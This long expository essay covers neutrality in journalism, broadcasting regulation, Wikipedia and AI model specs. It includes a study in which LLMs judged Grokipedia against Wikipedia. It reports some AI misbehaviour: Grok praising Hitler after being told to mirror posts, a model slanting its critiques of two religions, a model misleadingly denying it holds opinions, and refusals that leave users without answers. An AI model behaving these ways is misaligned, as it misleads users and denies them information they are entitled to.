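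Lowery's criticism is most convincing about who works in a newsroom and whom its reporters call. An editor who has heard only the police account of a shooting may take it for the neutral one, and even an open-minded editor won't learn what a witness saw if nobody calls the witness. Moral clarity is less useful when decent people disagree, because people can feel just as certain when they are wrong. One reporter may feel certain that abortion is murder and another that banning it is tyranny, but their editor still has to produce a single news page for readers on both sides.

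## How newsrooms and encyclopedias try to produce neutral articles

An editor in that position can't make either reporter less certain, but can ask for documents, have a second person check them, and hold the story if they don't support it. Newsrooms, regulators and encyclopedias have tried to design procedures that let people with strong opinions produce fair articles.

### Objectivity as a method

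In 1920 the American journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz examined three years of *The New York Times*'s reporting on the Russian Revolution for *A Test of the News*. To avoid arguing about whether the revolution was good, they compared the reports with a few undisputed facts, such as that the Bolsheviks were still in power in 1920. The newspaper had reported 91 times that the Bolsheviks were about to fall or had already fallen. Lippmann and Merz thought that reporters and editors had believed what they did because of their hopes and fears, and didn't accuse the reporters of lying.

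Sincerity hadn't prevented these mistakes, so Lippmann wanted journalists to learn from scientists. In *Liberty and the News*, published the same year, he argued that people in a diverse society can share a method of testing claims even though their aims will differ.

In *The Elements of Journalism* (2001), Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel argue that the journalist's method should be objective because the journalist can't be. They say reporters should add nothing that didn't happen, tell readers how they know what they report, do their own reporting where they can, and stay humble about how much they understand. One of their examples is the "prosecutorial editing" that Sandra Rowe used at *The Oregonian*, a newspaper in Portland. An editor goes through a story line by line and asks the reporter, "How do we know this?" For the sentence "Restaurants cut 500 jobs after the rise", the editor might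 ask who counted the jobs and whether restaurants in the next state cut jobs too.

Kovach and Rosenstiel don't consider a neutral tone essential and warn that it can hide a lack of checking. But their method is better at catching false statements than omissions. A checker who confirmed CBO's poverty figure might not notice that the article left out its estimate of lost jobs.

### Tuchman's objection

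The sociologist Gaye Tuchman watched newspaper reporters at work and was skeptical of their methods. Her paper *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972) describes reporters who have a few hours to finish a story and worry about libel suits and angry superiors. Suppose a senator says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in some type of missile. A reporter can't check this by the deadline, but can confirm that the senator said it and then telephone the defence secretary for a denial. The story now quotes both sides accurately, but the reader still doesn't know whether the senator's claim is true.

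Tuchman lists other such habits, including adding supporting facts, putting the most important facts first and using quotation marks. Reporters can use quotation marks to keep their own opinions out of a story, or to include those opinions by finding somebody else who will express them. Tuchman calls these habits a ritual because they have little to do with finding the truth, though they help a newspaper defend itself.

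Her criticism is convincing about the missile story. The reporter would have printed the same two quotations whichever country was ahead, so readers can't learn anything about missiles from them. Her criticism is less convincing about Rowe's line-by-line questions, because they can stop a story from appearing. An editor can roughly test any newsroom rule by asking whether it has ever made the staff change or drop a story they wanted to run.

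### The Fairness Doctrine

American newspapers choose their own procedures, but from 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, imposed one on radio and television. Under the Fairness Doctrine, a station had to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. The views didn't need equal time, and the station could present them in separate programmes. The FCC mostly waited for complaints, then reviewed the station's overall coverage of the issue.

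The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, in a case about a radio preacher who had attacked the journalist Fred Cook on air. The court agreed with Cook that he should get free airtime to reply, reasoning that many more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, later reported that Democrats had encouraged complaints like Cook's to make right-wing broadcasting expensive.

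By 1987 the FCC had decided that cable and new stations had made the scarcity of broadcast channels a poor argument for the fairness doctrine, and that the doctrine discouraged the debate it was supposed to promote. A station could avoid most complaints by avoiding controversy. In theory this violated its duty to cover public issues, but the FCC rarely enforced that duty.

Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa tested the FCC's claim in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997) and found that news, talk and similar formats grew from about 7 percent of AM radio stations in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995. This fits the claim, but AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM, and cheap satellite links had made national talk shows possible. The growth of these formats also doesn't show that listeners heard more than one side.

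Cigarette advertising is a good example for supporters of the fairness doctrine. In 1967 the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements also had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Cigarette consumption per person fell while these messages were on the air. But this was an unusually easy case, since the advertisers had been paying for only one side and the evidence favoured the other. Supporters have a weaker argument when they blame the doctrine's repeal for Fox News, which started nine years later. The doctrine might not have applied to Fox News anyway, because it is a cable channel.

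### Due impartiality

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, requires "due impartiality" in radio and television news. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so broadcasters needn't divide time equally or represent every argument. They can report that the measles vaccine is safe without including someone who denies it. They can also balance a programme on a political controversy with another in the same series. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what is due in each case.

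Ofcom also bars politicians from reading the news in news programmes, with rare exceptions. It found GB News in breach after Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative member of Parliament, announced breaking news while presenting a discussion programme. In February 2025 the High Court ruled for GB News, because the rule covered only news programmes and a current affairs programme like Rees-Mogg's can't also be a news programme. Ofcom withdrew its findings and proposed extending the rule to news in any kind of programme. The type of programme was a poor guide to whether viewers needed protecting, since they heard a politician read the news either way.

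The BBC's most serious recent failure began a week before the American election of 2024, when its programme *Panorama* joined two parts of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021 that were more than 50 minutes apart. The edit made it look as if he had told his supporters to march with him to the Capitol and fight. The BBC's standards committee discussed the edit months later, but no rule required anyone to tell viewers, and the BBC didn't correct it publicly. In November 2025 *The Daily Telegraph* published a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the committee, that criticised the edit and much else. The BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned within days, its chairman apologised, and Trump sued the following month. Prescott's broader charges of bias are hard to settle, but anyone can check the edit against a recording of the speech.

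### From Nupedia's rule to Wikipedia's

A broadcaster can balance one programme with a later one, but someone who looks up homeopathy in an encyclopedia will probably read only one article about it. Nupedia's *Editorial Policy Guidelines* (2000) therefore required each article to be neutral. Writers had to ask whether readers would find it "very difficult or impossible" to tell the author's view on anything experts disputed even slightly. They had to mention opposing views that a significant minority of experts, or of "concerned parties", took seriously. If they included objections to one view, they had to include the most serious objections to its rivals. They could say which view was most popular, as long as they didn't imply that this made it correct.

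Nupedia's editors enforced the policy by reviewing everything before publication. An editor assigned each topic, usually to an expert. A lead reviewer then exchanged comments with the writer, a group of specialists suggested revisions, and copyeditors corrected the language. The project produced 21 articles in its first year. By early 2001 Nupedia also linked to Wikipedia from its home page, describing it as a "complementary wiki-based fun project". A wiki is a website that its visitors can edit.

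Wales and Sanger kept the aim but dropped the reviewers in *NeutralPointOfView*, Wikipedia's first page on the subject. Wales, who wrote nearly all of it, asked for wording on which "both supporters and opponents can agree", or at least the reasonable ones. He thought the easiest way to achieve this was to write about what people believe rather than what is so. He said that he considered laissez-faire capitalism the best social system, but that an article shouldn't argue for it. In January 2002 Sanger put the rule more strictly, writing that an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct".

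Wikipedia's current policy is for editors to represent significant views from reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". An article can follow this rule of due weight and still fail Nupedia's test, which was whether readers would find it hard to tell what the author believed. In 2020, for example, the article on homeopathy began by calling it pseudoscientific, which made the editors' view clear.

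### Why Wikipedians changed the rule

Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, studied the opening sections of 63 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism. He put each year's version into one of five categories. These ranged from articles that presented a fringe view as normal and didn't criticise it, through articles in the style of "some say X, others say Y", to articles that stated the opposing view as fact and explained what was wrong with the fringe view. Between 2001 and 2020 the articles moved clearly toward criticising fringe views, and none moved the other way.

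Some editors wanted this because "advocates say" and "critics say" made homeopathy look like an open question, although mainstream scientists overwhelmingly rejected it. They also worried that poorly sourced medical articles could harm readers, and set a higher standard for medical sources in 2008. They thought some sources deserved more trust than others, so an article shouldn't present a strong study's finding as one party's opinion.

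These reasons don't fully explain why the editors won. In Steinsson's account, they won some early disputes, including arbitration cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006. Many of their opponents then quit or lost the right to edit. The winners stayed, gained experience and wrote more of the guidelines, which helped them win later disputes. Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules but lent credence to pseudohistory and anti-gay rhetoric. So the wording of the rule mattered less than who remained to interpret it. Wales had noticed something similar in 2006, when he said, roughly, that neutral point of view is a term of art that a community fills with meaning over time.

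Steinsson approves of the result, which is easy to understand in the case of homeopathy. But he describes the winning camp as liberal and opposed to pseudoscience, and the losing camp as more sympathetic to conservatism and conspiracy theories. The evidence against homeopathy is no reason to discount conservative views on taxes. If conservatives and supporters of pseudoscience left together, their departures could have improved the medical articles while narrowing the range of views in the political ones.

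### Sanger's call to restore the original

In the Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* (2026), Sanger complains that Wikipedia's editors began discouraging "undue weight" for discredited ideas in August 2005. He says that they had officially allowed Wikipedia to call theories "fringe" in its own voice by February 2009 and had added "false balance" to the policy by August 2011. In July 2018 they introduced a large table rating sources' reliability. Sanger says that they then restricted most conservative sources, so views found mainly in those sources came to count as fringe.

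In his 2025 essay, he asks Wikipedia to return to its earlier approach. Editors would attribute words such as "debunked", "far-right" and "conspiracy theorist" to whoever uses them, and would accept a much wider range of sources, including blogs and tweets by relevant people. An article could report that astronomers consider the flat-Earth theory pseudoscience, but could not state this as fact. Competing views would generally get equal space.

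Sanger's last proposal, equal space, goes further than the policy he wants to restore. He writes in the Washington Examiner that early Wikipedia allowed articles to give extreme minority views less attention, and Nupedia required articles to include a view only if a significant minority took it seriously. Equal space would also mislead readers about vaccines, for the reasons shown in Dixon and Clarke's experiment. His objection that choosing sources already takes a side is much better, since an article can represent its sources in exact proportion and still be slanted if the sources are.

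Sanger can no longer argue for this on Wikipedia. Its editors banned him in July 2026 for canvassing, which means recruiting people to sway a discussion, according to The Signpost (2026), the editors' own newspaper. The ban was for his conduct, not his opinions, but it removed one more critic of the current rule.

### How open editing settles a sentence

Suppose an editor writes that minimum wages "destroy jobs", and another changes this to "may reduce employment". If the first editor objects, editors usually restore the older wording while the two argue on the article's talk page, where anyone can join in. If they can't agree, they can take the question to a noticeboard that many other editors read. A change needs "consensus", which editors work out from the arguments and sometimes from a vote. Without it, the old wording stays. When editors keep reversing one another, elected administrators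 or an elected arbitration committee can punish them, but these bodies mainly judge behaviour and leave the wording to everyone else.

The procedure produces stable articles, though it favours the article's original content and editors with the time and experience to keep arguing. It also doesn't guarantee neutral text, which the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, seems to accept. In draft advice to researchers, which *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2025) criticises, the foundation explained that the policy means "neutral editing" and not necessarily "neutral content". Reagle similarly described neutrality on Wikipedia "as a process and frame of mind" in a talk summarised by Joho the Blog. The blogger asked whether this only moved the problem, since somebody still has to decide which groups the wording should satisfy, and Reagle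 agreed that this was difficult.

### Whether opposing editors reduce slant

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that few researchers have rigorously studied how Wikipedia's neutrality policy works in practice. An exception is *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), in which the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured the slant of about 28,000 articles on American politics. They looked for phrases that one party's members of Congress used more than the other's. Republicans, for instance, say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". Wikipedia's early political articles leaned Democratic on average, and the lean shrank over the following decade.

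The average slant moved mostly because people added new articles that leaned the other way, rather than because editors corrected one another. The typical article kept roughly the slant it started with, so the change in the average doesn't help someone who reads only one article.

Their later study, which compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and the expert-written *Encyclopædia Britannica*, had more encouraging results for revision. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted and leaned further toward the Democrats, but the difference in slant was smaller for articles that editors had revised more. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, and the two encyclopedias hardly differed in slant per word. Both studies measure vocabulary, so an article that avoids party phrases but leaves out half the evidence would look neutral.

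In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues estimated each Wikipedia editor's politics from whether the editor worked mostly on liberal or conservative subjects. Articles with a balanced mix of committed editors from both sides were of higher quality than articles whose editors agreed with one another, especially in politics. The mixed groups argued for longer, but they kept to the subject and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often. The study measured quality rather than neutrality, and good articles may attract a wider range of editors. If arguments between opponents do improve articles, the departures that Steinsson describes make articles worse, because the remaining editors have fewer opponents to argue with.

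### Neutrality editors and outside audits

Sanger proposed a different remedy in his 2015 essay. Publishers already pay people to correct spelling and check facts, and he thinks they should also pay neutrality editors to apply detailed written guidelines. His model is ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. (He discloses that its publisher had invested in a company of his.) ProCon's staff told him that people with varied political views give "brutally honest feedback" on each draft.

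Sanger helped Ballotpedia hire its first two writers for this work. As a test, the leading candidates reviewed a report that Ballotpedia had already published. Sanger had found only a few problems in a quick read, and he was surprised at how many more the candidates found. Nearly all of them were subtle and easy to fix. His story, like the experiments on biased wording, supports the case for a second reader. It doesn't show that the candidates would have agreed with one another, or that readers would have noticed the difference.

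He also wants proof that the procedure works, so he thinks a publisher should print its principles, show how it enforces them, have readers and outside auditors judge the results, and publish what they find. This would answer Tuchman fairly well, because a newsroom can perform a ritual for years without learning whether it helps, and an outside audit might reveal that it doesn't. Audits are expensive if people have to read thousands of articles, so researchers have begun to use language models instead.

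### Four AI judges and two encyclopedias

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by its language model, Grok. Musk had accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias, and xAI presented Grokipedia as more neutral. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested that claim on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries who served in government between 2016 and 2023 and had an article in both encyclopedias.

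Four language models from different companies rated every article: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, and the scale ran from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor", with "fully neutral" in the middle. Averaged over the four models, 39 percent of the ratings of Grokipedia's articles were something other than neutral, compared with 29.7 percent for Wikipedia's. These are shares of ratings rather than articles, since the models often disagreed about the same article.

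| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

When the judges found bias, it was more often in the politician's favour, especially on Grokipedia. To see which politicians benefited, Vlahos and colleagues used experts' ratings of each politician's party on nine scales. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. They also favoured politicians from parties committed to free elections, which a simple left-right divide doesn't explain. Wikipedia's articles were somewhat more favourable to politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration, and showed no clear lean on economics. Together, the nine scales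 explained 22 percent of the variation in the ratings of Grokipedia's articles and 6 percent for Wikipedia's.

These leans are modest. The strongest was Grokipedia's on economics, where a party one standard deviation further right was associated with a rating 0.22 points more favourable, on a scale from −2 to 2.

The judges differed far more from one another than the encyclopedias did. Across both encyclopedias, Claude rated 25 percent of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9 percent. All four judges gave an article the same rating only 24 percent of the time, although their ratings were within one point of each other 88 percent of the time. Without Claude's strict ratings, the average share of biased ratings falls to about 24 percent for Grokipedia and 18 percent for Wikipedia, and the gap shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 6. A different panel would have produced a different number,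 so "39 percent biased" is not a fact about Grokipedia alone.

The comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable than either figure. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Both encyclopedias covered the same people, so Grokipedia can't have scored worse merely by covering more scandalous ones. The result also doesn't seem to depend on using Wikipedia's definition of neutrality. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same.

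Four judges can still make the same mistake. Researchers have found that most leading language models lean left of centre, though the evidence on Grok is mixed, and a judge with that lean might see favouritism in a fair article about a right-wing politician. Models also learn from Wikipedia's text, so they may have learned to treat its tone as neutral, and removing a definition from the instructions wouldn't change that. Earlier studies found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's, which could give a judge more chances to find a slanted phrase, and the analysis didn't adjust for length. Sanger would probably also object to the experts, because their party ratings come from the V-Dem project. He criticises the project's institute as a source for Wikipedia's description of the Republicans as "right-wing to far-right".

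Vlahos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet compared the models' ratings with people's, and suggest doing so on a sample of the articles. The raters' politics would matter. The models' ratings would be much more convincing if left-wing and right-wing readers both found Grokipedia's articles on right-wing politicians too favorable. If only the left-wing readers did, the four models' ratings might simply reflect a left-wing bias.

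## Rules for what AI systems should write on contested questions

A language model answers within seconds and no editor reads the draft, whereas Wikipedia's editors can argue about one sentence for months. The company that builds the model therefore has to decide beforehand how it should treat political questions. Fisher and colleagues think perfect neutrality is impossible, but they describe eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to everything one system writes, and one to all the systems that people can use.

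### Four ways to answer one question

Suppose a user asks whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $17.

| Option | What the system might write | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | I can't help with political questions. | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour and has not changed since 2009. | The question goes unanswered, and the chosen fact may favour a side |
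| Reasonable pluralism | Supporters say a full-time job should cover a worker's bills. Opponents say some of the lowest-paid workers would lose their jobs. | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and the full answer is long |
| Output transparency (labelled bias) | Yes, because workers as a group would gain more than they lost. This answer takes the supporters' side. | The user gets one side's case and may be persuaded despite the label |

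A refusal is easy to recognise, and it treats both sides alike if the system refuses both. A system that declines to argue for a $17 minimum wage but readily argues against one favours the opponents, though a user who sees only one of the answers can't tell. Refusal can also do harm, for instance if members of a minority ask what their rights are and get no reply.

Fisher and colleagues illustrate avoidance with the question of how much of a budget should go to schools. A system could reply that schools serve students aged 5 to 18, which is safe but useless. It could also reply that schools currently get 30 percent, which is more informative, but some readers will take it as a recommendation to keep that share.

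Reasonable pluralism comes closest to strongest-case presentation but requires less. Fisher and colleagues define it formally as an answer containing a set of reasonable viewpoints, and a system could satisfy this definition with the weakest argument for each. Systems can also use it where they shouldn't. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer, but the model presented several views 68.8 percent of the time.

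Labelling a model's bias informs users but may not protect them from its influence. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. Disclosure didn't protect people in the experiment with the jar of coins either.

A company could choose among these options with a fixed decision tree, which outsiders can inspect. It could instead train the system on the answers users prefer, which is more flexible but may favour the majority's opinions. The tree works well for "Where can I vote?" but less well for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", which is politically disputed even though it has a factual answer. A branch that separates factual questions from policy questions would help.

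### One system and many systems

Uniform neutrality means that a system's answer doesn't depend on who is asking. Fisher and colleagues write this as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where the system M gives roughly the same answer to question x whether it has information K or L about the user. A Texan and a Californian who ask about the minimum wage should therefore get roughly the same answer. But a system that told everybody to support the $17 minimum wage bill would also satisfy the formula, and Fisher and colleagues accept that uniform answers can still be biased.

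An AI system that practices reflective neutrality adopts each user's leaning. The name comes from therapists who repeat a patient's thought without judging it. The comparison makes the system sound more neutral than it is, because a therapist who says "You feel that employers are greedy" hasn't agreed, whereas the system would go on to argue that they are. Users may like such a system, but it would tend to reinforce whatever they already believe.

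With system transparency, a company publishes its system's leanings and lets people decide whether to use it. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show leanings on economic and social questions separately. It would also list likely sources of bias, such as the training data and the people who rated the system's answers. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

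Their last technique, neutrality through diversity, relies on a range of systems with different biases, like the newspapers on a newsstand. The formal definition requires the variance of the systems' answers to exceed a threshold, but answers can vary widely and still all favour one side. Five systems that recommended minimum wages of $15, $17, $20, $25 and $30 would all favour a rise. Diversity also doesn't help someone who uses only one system.

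Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Refusal, avoidance and uniform neutrality rate well on safety and badly on agency, while the other five techniques rate badly on safety and well on agency. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Some seem harsh, since giving the case for each side on the minimum wage is not dangerous. But the pattern helps explain why companies that worry about different failures write different rules.

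### OpenAI's rules

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks for both kinds of neutrality (OpenAI, 2025). On questions with several perspectives, a model should "present the strongest arguments for each position". On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance.

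In the same edition, OpenAI told models to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. The two criteria can conflict, since a popular view may be badly supported. OpenAI also didn't specify whose acceptance counts. Sceptics of the measles vaccine would get far more space if acceptance were measured among the public rather than among doctors.

OpenAI made an exception for "fundamental human rights violations", such as slavery and genocide, which a model should clearly call wrong. The exception is sensible for those examples but harder to apply to abortion. Opponents say abortion violates a fetus's right to life, and supporters say a ban violates a woman's right to control her body, so a model that applied the exception to either claim would be taking a side.

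The company also discouraged refusal, arguing that declining to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Users could still ask for only one side. In OpenAI's examples, a model agrees to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys and that Stalin was a good leader, though it mentions the millions of deaths.

Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models had even more freedom. One could instruct a model to oppose affirmative action in every conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), however, describes OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages, the instructions a company adds to a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own product, ChatGPT. A model that is neutral in one product can therefore argue for one side in another without users being told.

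OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised these rules around five values in October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Sanger defends neutral writing for much the same reason.

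*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the editions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI's "red-line" principles, which include the commitment about ChatGPT, did not change, and users can still explicitly override many defaults. OpenAI added a warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". It also adjusted some defaults, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so the 2025 sentences are a better guide to its general approach than to its current wording.

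An August 2026 update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for loaded questions such as "Why do minimum wages destroy jobs?"

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on virtue in Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its model to have. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people with very different politics. It says Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Claude should also be willing to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold, in terms that the view's supporters would recognise. This is close to Rapoport's first rule. Anthropic adds that none of this justifies false balance.

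Anthropic gave more specific instructions in the system prompts it published in late 2025. If a user asks Claude to argue for a position, Claude should give the best case its defenders would give, present it as theirs, and finish with opposing views or disputed facts. OpenAI's 2025 rules did not require that last step. The step protects a reader who mistakes a requested argument for a balanced account, but it may annoy a debater who wanted only one side and already knows the other.

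Google puts more weight on a neutral stance. Under its published aims, the Gemini app should not express opinions of its own unless a user asks it to, and should offer several views where people disagree. In 2024 Google also announced that Gemini would decline many questions about elections. Meta, by contrast, suggested that developers instruct its Llama 4 models not to refuse political prompts. When it released the models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to articulate both sides of a contentious issue.

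xAI's published instructions put objectivity, or at least independence, ahead of neutrality. In 2025 the company told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective views in the media were biased. It also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but deleted that line in July, after Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. The company mainly blamed other instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering, which shows how badly mirroring can go wrong. Later instructions asked Grok for its own reasoned perspective, independent of Elon Musk's stated beliefs.

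| Company | Strongest cases? | Neutral stance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2025 edition) | Yes, for each position | Yes by default, except on fundamental human rights |
| Anthropic | Yes, especially when a user asks for a case | Usually: Claude may have a view but shouldn't volunteer it |
| Google | Several views, not necessarily at their best | Yes, unless the user asks for an opinion |
| Meta | Both sides, not necessarily at their best | Implied by its aim of removing bias |
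| xAI | Sources from all parties | No: Grok may reach its own conclusion |

### Whether a model should share its opinion

A model, like a reporter, can write a slanted answer without stating an opinion. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. For Christianity, it produced a long list of harms. For Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack", criticised particular laws and movements, and stressed that Muslims are diverse. It never said which religion it preferred. Either answer might be defensible alone, so a user who saw only one would have trouble noticing that the model treated the two religions differently.

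Rules about opinions are also easier to check than rules about slant, which may tempt a company to rely on them. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, a news article about OpenAI's own bias test, the company never defined "bias", and one of the behaviours it tried to reduce was ChatGPT acting as if it had political opinions. A model can do well on that part of the test by not stating any opinions of its own. The test also covered one-sided answers, which a model can still give without stating an opinion.

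There are still good reasons for AI systems to withhold their opinions. A popular model that reveals a political opinion could push millions of people in the same direction, far more than the one class a teacher might influence. OpenAI argued in 2025 that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy. And if readers react to a model as they did to *Nature* after it endorsed Biden, those who disagree with the model's opinion may stop trusting its facts.

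Declining to give an opinion is different from denying that one exists. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, one of OpenAI's approved answers begins, "I don't have any opinions on that". This may be a fair description of a model whose answer changes whenever someone rewords the question. But if the model consistently supports affirmative action when users make it choose, the denial is misleading, even if nobody knows whether a model can believe anything. Under OpenAI's own honesty rules, models should not withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding.

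In another of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side, and the model jokes that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". To test whether the model favors one side, suppose 100 users ask the same question. A fair coin would give about 50 yeses, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. If 90 users got a yes, the result would be eight standard deviations above 50, and the model would be leaning toward yes.

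Anthropic's approach is more candid, because Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. A company could go further and publish how often its model chooses each side. The model could then refer curious users to the figures without bringing them up in every answer about affirmative action. That would combine reticence with Fisher and colleagues' system transparency.

### The American order on "ideologically neutral" AI

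President Donald Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Neither principle requires a model to present each side's strongest case.

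The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, told agencies in December 2025 how to apply the order. They must obtain a vendor's rules for acceptable use, documents describing the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and new contracts must let agencies cancel if a vendor doesn't comply. The order stays in force unless a president revokes it or a court blocks it.

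Supporters can point out that the government is a customer, and customers may specify what they want. Patten's argument about the lacrosse facility also helps them, because taxpayers of every party pay for these models. They can also cite failures that Trump's order mentions, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures and a model that said users shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI agreed with the administration on the second case. Its 2025 rules require a model to answer "Yes" to a similar question, whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to prevent nuclear war.

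The main objection is that this lets a government define neutrality, and this one took its examples from only one side. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it covers. Yet whether employers discriminate is partly a factual question. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and CVs with white-sounding names got about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A truthful model should report that result, but a cautious vendor might worry that an official would call it ideology.

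The purchasing guidance reduces this danger because it mostly requires documents and doesn't prescribe answers. The ban on hidden partisan judgements is also reasonable, and a future administration could apply it to conservative judgements as easily as to progressive ones. The list of suspect concepts is much harder to defend as neutral. If a later president kept the order but replaced those concepts with "Christian nationalism" and "free-market fundamentalism", many of its present supporters would probably object.

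Companies face a similar objection. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the idea that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its rules, and made some changes where they disagreed, but it still decided which changes to make. A user who dislikes the result can switch to a competitor. If every major vendor adjusted its public models to win federal contracts, switching would help less because the models would be less varied, and neutrality through diversity depends on that variety.

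In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes letting the people who disagree on a question judge a model's answers. The standard is maximum equal approval, meaning that the opposing sides approve of an answer equally and as much as possible.

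## Testing AI answers by the approval of opposing readers

To apply this standard, Stray would show the same answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view, among others. Stray would ask this rather than whether it is the answer they want, because many would want one that agrees with them. Supporters and opponents of a $17 minimum wage can both say that an answer represents their view fairly without agreeing about wages.

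Under a simpler test, an answer would be neutral if it changed nobody's opinion. Stray points out that a company could train a model to pass this test, but the model would have to hide, or argue against, the facts most likely to change a user's mind. Under maximum equal approval, an answer may persuade people as long as both sides think they were treated fairly.

### The frontier and the equal point

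Equal approval isn't a sufficient test, because an answer that both sides hate equally would pass. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) first rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the best equal answer is the one among them with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

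In symbols, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval of answer y to question x. An answer y is on the frontier P(x) if there is no other answer y′ for which

s₁(x, y′) ≥ s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y′) ≥ s₂(x, y), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

The best equal answer is then

y* = the y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|.

Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls, so the two can be equal at only one level. That level exists if small changes in wording change approval only slightly and each side has some answer that it likes more than the other side does. But researchers can test only a few answers, so they may have to accept the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

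Choosing the answer with the most equal approval can lower one side's approval by much more than it raises the other's. Suppose one answer scores 0.61 with both sides and another scores 0.60 with one side and 0.90 with the other. Both are on the frontier, and the rule picks the first, which scores 0.01 higher with one side but 0.29 lower with the other. Stray and colleagues allow other measures of imbalance, but comparing ratios or maximizing the lower score would also favor the first answer here.

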